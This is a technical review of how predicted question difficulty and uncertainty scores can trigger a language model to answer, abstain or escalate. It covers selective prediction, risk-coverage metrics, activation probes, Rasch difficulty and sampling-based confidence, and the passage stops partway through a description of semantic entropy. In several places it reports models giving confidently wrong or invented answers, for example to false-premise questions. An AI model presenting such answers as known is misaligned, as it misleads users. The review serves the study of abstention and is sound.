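# Using predicted question difficulty to decide when a language model should answer, abstain or hand over

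## The choice between answering, abstaining and handing over

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A question-answering system built on such a model will answer almost any question, and its false answers usually read as smoothly as its true ones. A false answer presented to the user as if it were known is called a hallucinated answer. One way to keep hallucinated answers from users is to estimate how likely the model is to get each question wrong, and to abstain or hand the question over when that estimate is too high.

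The system can then answer, abstain (decline to answer), or escalate, which means passing the question to a larger model or to a person. Abstaining may withhold a correct answer. A larger model usually gets more questions right, but it costs more to run and can also hallucinate. Escalating to a person takes time.

A trigger determines which action the system takes. It consists of a confidence score and a threshold. The confidence score can be any number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. One score can have several thresholds. For example, a system might answer when the score is above 0.8, try a larger model between 0.5 and 0.8, and ask a person below 0.5.

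### Before the answer or after it

A trigger can act before the model has written anything, using only the question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short decision at this point, either to solve the question themselves or to delegate it to a stronger system. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict success from the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer, so the model doesn't need to write a decision.

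The system can also decide after the model has written an answer. A separate estimator scores the answer, and the system withholds it if the score falls below the threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective answering. The estimator has more evidence at this stage, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words or the agreement among several answers to the same question, but the system has already used the compute to generate the answer. The decision to use a larger model can also come before or after an answer. A router picks a model before any model has answered, while a cascade lets a smaller model answer first and sends the question to a larger one if the answer is doubtful.

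Yang and colleagues compared judging mathematics questions before and after the model answers them. They used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and a score that averages performance over the two decisions (1 is perfect). Methods that used only the question, without special training, scored at most 0.57. Scoring one finished answer gave 0.76, and checking the agreement of five answers gave 0.78. Their trained model reached 0.80 before answering, using about 151 tokens (word fragments) per question. A finished answer therefore provides a lot of useful evidence, though in this setting training made up for not having it.

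### The reject option

The idea of letting a system abstain is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the best possible rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, and a general relation between its error rate and its reject rate. Chow's approach assigns penalties to errors and rejections and minimises the expected penalty. A later section derives the resulting threshold. The approach assumes that the designer knows the underlying probabilities in full, which is rarely true in practice.

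El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its present vocabulary. They described a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that decides whether to give it or abstain. They also asked how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. If the designer has a finite list of candidate classifiers and one of them is perfect, the system can answer only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree, and the share of inputs it refuses shrinks as the data grow. With an infinite family of candidates, even one as simple as all linear classifiers, the system must refuse everything in some cases.

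Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to modern image classifiers, using the largest of the network's output values as the score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time, while the network still handled almost 60% of the images. Kamath, Jia and Liang applied selective prediction to question answering in 2020. Selective prediction is harder with language models because they write free text instead of picking from a fixed list that contains the right label, and the questions they are asked may have no right answer.

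### Measuring a trigger

Five measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of questions the system answers | 80 answers to 100 questions: coverage is 80% |
| Selective risk | Share of wrong answers among the questions answered | 8 of those 80 answers are wrong: selective risk is 10% |
| Matched coverage | Comparison of two methods when both answer the same share | Both answer 60 of 100; one makes 6 errors, the other 9, and the first is better |
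| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 answers with a stated probability of 0.8, 80 turn out right |
| AUROC | Chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one | Correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3: 5 of 6 pairs are in the right order, so 0.83 |

In symbols, if a system receives N questions and answers a set A of them, then

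coverage = |A| / N

selective risk = (number of wrong answers in A) / |A|

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the score is informative. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

Matched coverage matters because a model can easily reduce its hallucinated answers by answering fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. We can't tell from these figures which model abstains better, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong answers that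 users see, but on average it doesn't change selective risk. A fall in the raw count of hallucinated answers is therefore weak evidence that a trigger works.

### Ranking questions and stating probabilities

A score can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Squaring a perfectly calibrated score between 0 and 1 keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve do not change, but an answer that is right 90% of the time now has a score of 0.81. Conversely, if a model gets 70% of questions right and every answer is given a score of 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

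A poorly calibrated score can still be used with a threshold if it ranks questions well by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point in defence of their own score, which critics had faulted as a poor probability. An operator with labelled test questions can measure the selective risk at each threshold, even if the scores aren't probabilities. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on users' own devices, found confidence near 100% on factual questions almost regardless of accuracy. That confidence shouldn't be read as a probability, but it could still serve in a trigger if the small differences near the top of the scale follow correctness.

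A system needs true probabilities when it has to compare a score with something else, such as a cost or another model's score. The router that Lugoloobi and colleagues built picks the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the estimated chance of success, c is the model's cost and λ is the weight given to cost. If the estimates for one model are ten percentage points too high, that model gets too many questions, even if the estimates rank its own successes and failures perfectly. An operator with labelled data can fairly easily correct this by mapping the scores onto observed frequencies, but rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can't fix a bad ranking.

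A model can delegate about the right share of problems but choose the wrong ones, as a result from Yang and colleagues shows. One of their trained models chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could in fact solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, which is worse than the 81.8% it would have scored by never delegating. A different training method raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

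### Questions with no right answer

Even a good difficulty score has to measure the right kind of difficulty. People use "difficulty" loosely to mean how hard humans find a question, how often a particular model gets it wrong, how unsure that model is of its answer, or even that the question has no answer. A trigger for abstaining or handing over that relies on one of these can miss questions that are difficult in another sense.

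The clearest case for abstaining is a question that has no available answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of question that call for abstention: those whose answer nobody knows, those with a false premise, those about events after the model's training, matters of opinion, those whose context lacks a needed detail, and those whose intent is unclear. For example, the arithmetic for a dog's dose at 5 mg per kilogram is trivial, but the total can't be calculated without the dog's weight. Researchers can therefore hold difficulty roughly constant and vary only whether an answer exists. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with paired school mathematics problems.

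A model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question is answerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on the models' output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but the same kind of classifier scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99 on that second task, though much of this came from the wording of the questions, which alone gave 0.87. On real questions from a Reddit forum, where wording was much less informative, activations fell to between 0.69 and 0.73 and output confidence to between 0.50 and 0.58. A threshold on answer confidence would therefore let through questions with false premises almost as readily as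 those with sound ones.

Whether a model flags a false premise can also depend on whether the premise is usable in the calculation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) attached invented facts to school word problems, some useless for the calculation, such as a character's birthplace, and some usable, such as a price. Across four models, the model flagged the question as unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the fact was usable. The instructions never told the models to reject the user's premises, so calculating with the price was arguably reasonable. It would be much less reasonable if the price came from a faulty document search.

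Models differ widely in how often they challenge false-premise or nonsense questions. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of ordinary ones. Arena, a site that compares models, put nonsense questions to 88 model configurations, and the share of replies that clearly pushed back ranged from 2% to 91%.

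### Uncertainty and difficulty

Uncertainty is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. From here on, question difficulty means how likely a given model is to get a question wrong. Systems use uncertainty to estimate difficulty, but the estimate can be wrong in both directions. A model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same right answer, which makes its uncertainty look high even though the answer is right. It may also give a wrong answer with high certainty. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong, with high certainty, under a differently framed prompt with the same meaning. It found such cases at rates of 9% to 43%. A certainty threshold strict enough to catch these errors would also discard many good answers.

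Measuring a question's difficulty requires asking it repeatedly, because a model usually draws its answers partly at random. Lugoloobi and colleagues had smaller models answer each question 50 times and a larger one 5 times, and took the share of correct answers as the success probability. If 30 of 50 answers are correct, the success probability is 0.6 and the difficulty is 0.4. Difficulty depends on both the model and its settings, so a question that is hard when the model answers once may be easy when the system takes a majority vote over five answers.

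Educational testers have long had a way to put such results on a common scale. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly as the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to 88% when it does so by two. The analyst can't observe θ or b directly, so they find the values that together best explain a table of right and wrong answers. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

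When the test-takers are students, b measures human difficulty. In the student data of *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), b runs from about −2.9 to 2.0, so a student of ability 0 would have about a 95% chance of answering the easiest question correctly and a 12% chance on the hardest. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They compared the results with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, and most correlations were weak. The number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their predictions of model difficulty matched human difficulty less closely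 as they let a model reason for longer. A trigger that uses human labels to send "hard" questions to a reviewer will therefore often send the wrong ones.

Even when a difficulty scale is fitted to language models, the Rasch formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that a model that is better overall is more likely to succeed on each question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Two models with 70 billion parameters differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one was better at adjective order and the other at logical deduction. Luo and colleagues add a term to the formula that raises or lowers the chance of success for each pairing of model and question. A difficulty estimate from other models is therefore at best a starting point for a trigger, and the operator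 needs an estimate for the model that will actually answer.

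## Predicting difficulty from the question alone

To estimate how difficult a question will be for a model, an operator can have the model answer a set of questions with known answers and fit a predictor to the results. The predictor then needs only the text of a new question, or the activations the model computes while reading it.

### Building the predictor

The first step is to have the model answer each training question several times, using the prompt and settings of the finished system. If the success probability is s, the share of right answers in K attempts typically misses it by about

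√(s(1 − s) / K)

If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.6, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.22 with five attempts and 0.07 with fifty. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used 30 attempts per question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

The operator then has to grade the answers, and careless grading can make a predictor look better than it is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions to reasoning problems. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the conclusions correct, while two stronger models used as judges marked only 5.5% correct. The keyword grades depended partly on wording, so a predictor that only detected wording appeared to predict correctness. Luck can also inflate a success rate. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number, such as 12 or 35, between 1 and 100, which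 a model picking numbers at random would get right about three times in four.

The grades then have to be converted into a label, which should match how the system will use the answers. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of answering a question correctly. If it answers five times, the chance that at least three answers are right is 0.68, and the chance that at least one is right is 0.99. Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if any of five answers was right, so this question would almost certainly be labelled solvable. A system that shows users one answer shouldn't rely on that label. For multiple-choice science questions, where a guess can be right by chance, they required three right answers out of five.

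The operator can now fit the predictor. Kadavath and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for a question with observed success rate s and predicted success probability p is

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p = s. They got the same effect by repeating questions in the training data. If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were right, it appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) instead uses the expected share of wrong answers as its target, which is the question's difficulty for that model.

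Finally, the operator tests the predictor on questions that were not used to fit it. This matters especially for probes, because each uses the activations of one layer of the network at one position in the prompt. There are many combinations to try, and the best one scores highest partly by chance. Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training questions to choose among the combinations, then scored the chosen one once on separate test questions. One of their probes for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an AUROC of 0.92 on the questions used to choose it and 0.63 on the test questions.

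### From word counts to activations

The easiest inputs to compute are surface features of the text, but general-purpose ones predict difficulty poorly. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, tested two readability formulas, based on sentence and word length, on four sets of questions. In seven of the eight comparisons, language models did better on the half of the questions that the formula rated as harder. Models also did better on the questions rated as harder by a popularity measure based on Wikipedia page views in three of the four sets.

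Features chosen to suit the task can do much better. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, four simple features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe on the model's activations when the predictors had to transfer to new problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested predictions slightly later, 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, and found that surface features predicted correctness across questions about as well as activations did. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a probe captures more than simple features do, so an operator should always fit those features too.

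Asking the model whether it can answer is easy but usually works poorly. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two models judge the difficulty of questions from six datasets, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.60. Yang and colleagues showed that training can fix this for decisions to solve or delegate, but it can also damage the model. Models trained to output the right decision kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions left performance intact. A separate probe avoids such damage because it doesn't change the model, but on two small models it scored about 0.70, compared with about 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

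An early predictor of this kind was P(IK), short for the probability that "I know". Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a language model and trained the whole network to use it to predict the model's probability of success. With a model of 52 billion parameters, training on trivia gave an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, and the probabilities were well calibrated. The same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing passages and 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and its probabilities on new tasks were mostly too low. Training on four kinds of task, not including GSM8K, raised the GSM8K score to 0.75.

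P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question. This is useful for systems that search documents before answering, because their chance of success depends on what the search returns.

A predictor like this might only measure how hard a question is for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 46% on the questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on those that only the other did. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. P(IK) therefore reflects what the particular model knows, but only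 slightly. A system that used it to decide when to abstain or hand over would identify questions that are hard for most models more reliably than questions that are hard only for its own model.

*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) appends a special token to the question and adjusts the network's computations only for that token, which avoids retraining the whole model and leaves its answers unchanged. On a mix of knowledge and mathematics questions, the method predicted whether an 8-billion-parameter model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.76 for a separate classifier that saw only the text. On everyday chat prompts the gap was much smaller, 0.90 against 0.86.

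### A probe for factual questions

Simple probes can work without changing the model at all. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations for the questions that a model went on to answer correctly, and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, w, and the score of a new question is how far its activations h lie along that direction:

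score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score isn't a probability, but it can be used to rank questions. It was compared with the confidence that each model stated in advance and with a classifier trained on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models. The probe and the classifier were trained only on trivia questions.

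| Test questions | Text embeddings | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

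For five of the six models, text embeddings did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but they were much less useful on other questions. The classifier had probably learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, and this doesn't help with a list of cities. The probe also worked well on other factual questions and on sums, but it performed close to chance on word problems.

In that last result, training on trivia did not transfer to word problems. The trivia-trained P(IK) had the same weakness, doing well on sums but poorly on word problems. Success on word problems can still be predicted before the model answers, since Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K itself and reached 0.77 with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. An operator whose users ask for calculations should therefore train the predictor on calculations.

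Even on factual questions, some wrong answers get high scores. One model's highest-scoring errors included giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A person can be well known enough to produce a high score even when the model gets their birth year wrong. When models replied "I don't know", the question usually had a very low score, so the probe may measure something close to the model's readiness to answer.

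### Human difficulty as a stand-in

Many question sets come with human difficulty ratings, and using them would save the work of sampling and grading a model's answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how far difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model differ inside a model. They used seven models, including GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort and several smaller Qwen models. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition mathematics sets MATH and AIME, a set of programming tasks, and E2H-AMC, which has about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores calculated from students' results.

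Two probes were trained on E2H-AMC using the same activations, one to predict student difficulty and the other to predict the model's success rate. Training and tuning used 800 problems, and testing used 2,975. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order is exactly right and 0 means no relation.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
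|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words used | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model success, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model success, words used | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model success, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

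The probes predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success. Some of this gap may come from the labels, since the student scores are based on large-scale exam data and the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B on only five answers per question. But the Qwen models answered each question 50 times, and their correlations still reached only 0.64. The correlation at high reasoning effort may also be low because GPT-OSS-20B solved 84% of the problems by majority vote at that setting, up from 60% at low effort. Many of its success rates must therefore be at or near 100%, which leaves little variation to predict.

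The same group also trained probes to predict whether a majority vote over five answers would be right. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. These are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME, and more than four-fifths of the fall comes from AIME, which has only 30 questions. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC of 0.375 there depends heavily on how the probe scored the two failures. On MATH, with 5,000 test questions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85 at every effort level. On E2H-AMC, which isn't part of the average, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69, which is better evidence that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict.

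The paper reports that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network recovers part of the loss, with an average of 0.76 at high effort. That average again depends on the two AIME failures. The neural network did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

A probe trained on human difficulty ratings may predict those ratings well, with a correlation of 0.87, yet rank the model's failures poorly, which makes it a risky trigger for abstaining or handing over. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their predictions of model success forecast GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than actual student scores did, at every level of reasoning effort. The correlation between predicted model difficulty and student difficulty also fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as effort increased. As a model reasons for longer, it solves more of the problems that students find hard, and its remaining failures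 are on other problems.

Reasoning length is misleading in a similar way. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them easily. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on human ratings of mathematics problems and likewise found that the probe's output differed substantially from the model's uncertainty about each next token.

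### Learning from every token

Zhu and colleagues use the whole of each training answer, though at test time their predictor needs only the question. They treat writing an answer as a series of states, one for each token, where state s_t contains the model's activations after t tokens. The value V of a state is the answer quality that the system can expect from that point on. At the end of an answer the value is the grade, R, and before that it depends on the expected value of the next state:

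V(s_t) = γ · E[V(s_{t+1})]

The discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 1 and answers are graded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then V(s_0), the value before the first token, is the probability that the model answers correctly. If γ is below 1, long answers lower the value even when they are right.

A small neural network estimates V from the activations. It is trained by temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, which moves the estimate at each token towards the discounted estimate at the next token, and the final estimate towards the grade. This passes information about the outcome back from the end of the answer to the question, so the trained network can score a new question without the language model generating any tokens.

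The tests used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that accept both images and text. The AUROC was 0.94 and 0.91 on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, but only 0.67 and 0.68 on GSM8K. A rival method that compares several finished answers reached 0.81 and 0.56 on MMBench. A question counted as easy only if the model got it right in all three attempts, a strict target that a question with a success probability of 0.8 would meet only 51% of the time. The comparison leaves out an ordinary probe trained on the question's activations, so the benefit of learning from every token is still unclear.

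The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.89 when the researchers trained it on science questions and tested it on MMBench, but only 0.66 when they trained it on yes/no questions and tested it on common-sense ones. When they trained it on one model's activations and applied it to another model, the AUROC was 0.47 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Activations are arranged differently in each model, so each model needs its own predictor.

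### Counting plausible wrong answers

Mozafari and colleagues start from the idea that a question is hard if many wrong answers seem about equally plausible. Their method, Q-DAPS, works from text alone, so it doesn't need access to activations. It prompts a language model for up to 20 wrong answers and a plausibility score from 0 to 100 for each. For the capital of China, Shanghai would score higher than Shenzhen. The method lowers the scores of candidates with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, because models tend to list famous names first. It then divides each score by the total, which gives shares q_1 to q_N, and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

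difficulty = −(Σ q_i log₂ q_i) / log₂ N

Dividing the entropy by log₂ N, where N is the number of candidates, gives a difficulty between 0 and 1. Suppose four candidates have adjusted scores of 90, 5, 3 and 2. Their shares are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so the entropy is 0.62 bits, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives a difficulty of 0.31. With scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the entropy is 1.85 bits and the difficulty is 0.92.

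The formula uses only each candidate's share of the total score, so four candidates that all score 5 out of 100 give the maximum difficulty of 1, just as four that all score 90 do. A question with no plausible wrong answer can therefore be rated very hard. Even so, the entropy worked better than the average plausibility score on all four datasets.

To test the method, Mozafari and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each dataset, split them at the median difficulty, and compared the accuracy of ten models on the two halves. They divided the gap in accuracy by the spread among the models. The result ranged from 0.75 to 1.09, compared with 0.22 to 0.48 for the best rival methods. However, the prompt that asks for wrong answers also contained the right one, which a deployed system doesn't have. Without it, the figures fell to between 0.51 and 0.83, still higher than those of the rival methods.

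They also report rank correlations as strong as −0.96 between difficulty and the number of models that answered correctly. These correlations compare averages over groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the noise that would affect a trigger applied to one question at a time. The experiments also measure difficulty across ten models together, so they don't show how well Q-DAPS would identify a particular model's failures. The method can easily use more compute than a short answer, because a model has to write out up to 20 candidates with reasons.

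### What the question can't show

Probes need much less computation. The model has to read the question anyway, and a linear probe adds only one multiplication of two lists of numbers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, though running the models on the training questions took most of the computation. They got robust results from as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. The method requires access to a model's activations, which many commercial services don't provide. With that access, probe-based routing makes savings by skipping a model that is likely to fail before it generates an answer.

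A predictor that uses only the question must give the same score to every answer the model might write. Suppose a model has a success probability of 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.5 on the other half, and a predictor outputs these probabilities exactly. Answering only the easier half cuts selective risk from 30% to 10%, at a coverage of 50%. The predictor's AUROC is still only 0.74, because its scores don't distinguish the harder questions the model will get right this time from those it will get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found a signal that separates two answers to the same question, but only after the model had begun to write.

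How much the question reveals also depends on the subject. *HARISSA* (2026), a system that chooses among models of different sizes, compared BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A classifier that saw only the text predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH but only 0.53 on MedQA. The wording of a question shows whether it needs a long chain of reasoning, but not whether the model has learned the medical fact it asks for. The model's activations can help show whether it has, and those read after it answers also contain information about what it wrote. For direct answers, *HARISSA*'s final policy mostly lets the model answer and then checks the result. But on a server, where skipping a model saves nearly all of its running time, the policy skips the 2-billion-parameter model on most questions.

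## Estimating uncertainty after the model has answered

Once the model has written an answer, the system can score that answer as well as the question. It can use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, further calls to the model, the model's activations, or the length of its output. Some of these signals require no computation beyond generating the answer, but others require much more. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) estimates that sampling many answers takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as generating one. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working, or trace, before each answer and can use thousands of tokens each time.

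### Token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to each token it writes. The probability of an answer of T tokens is the product of these:

P(answer) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T

The product shrinks as answers get longer. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the product is 0.62. An answer ten times as long with the same mix of probabilities would score below 0.01, even though the model was no less sure of each word. Systems therefore usually take the average of the logarithms:

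score = (1/T) Σ log p_t

This gives −0.12 for both answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say that the averaging has had some practical success but has little theory behind it. A related score averages the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

Both scores require a service that returns token probabilities, but no extra calls to the model. Their main weakness is that they measure uncertainty about wording along with uncertainty about facts.

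Reasoning adds another problem, because the reasoning trace has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and fitted a linear score that combined six signals. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a more probable answer counted as more likely to be wrong. The sign depends partly on the other five signals in the fit, and it didn't flip for the 32-billion-parameter model. Even so, an operator should check whether a higher log-probability goes with right or wrong answers for the model and reasoning mode they will use.

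### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score called P(True). The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability the model assigns to the reply "True". This requires one short extra call and access to that probability. A longer version first samples several answers and shows them to the model alongside the one being judged. Farquhar and colleagues used this version, generating ten extra answers and adding up to 20 example questions with correct verdicts to the prompt.

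The system can also ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer, which works with any service that returns text. The best recent models give informative numbers, at least by one measure. ConfidenceBench, a test from July 2026, scored 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% would score 0.1875. According to *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. But the Brier score depends on calibration as well as on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Well-calibrated confidence can still fail to separate them, so a good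 Brier score is weak evidence that stated confidence would work as a trigger.

Stated confidence also seems less useful when the model takes many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Agreement among samples

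The system can ask the model the same question K times and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as a confidence score. This method needs only the model's text output, but each sample requires generating another full answer. Comparing the answers is trivial when they are short, such as a number or an option letter.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement between samples with stated confidence on 17 tasks and three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. It also tested a plain average of the two. For example, if four of five samples agree and state an average confidence of 0.9, the combined score is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. The table gives the average AUROC.

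| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

On average, combining stated confidence with agreement between samples worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone sorts the questions into two groups, and stated confidence then ranks the questions within each group. Results varied widely between subjects. In law, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57, and the combined score with eight samples reached 0.68.

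Althoubi found no such benefit from combining signals. A score that combined six signals, fitted on one mathematics benchmark, did no better than agreement alone on four other benchmarks. But none of the six was a confidence the model stated as a number, so this result may not conflict with the earlier one.

Multiple-choice tests limit the AUROC that any of these scores can reach, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. Gemma-3-12B got 39% of a set of four-option science questions right. If it picked at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that no score based on the model's own output could then have an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is a better result against a maximum of 0.735 than against a maximum of 1.

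### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers are harder to compare, since two samples can say the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning before it measures how spread out they are. The method of Farquhar and colleagues has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
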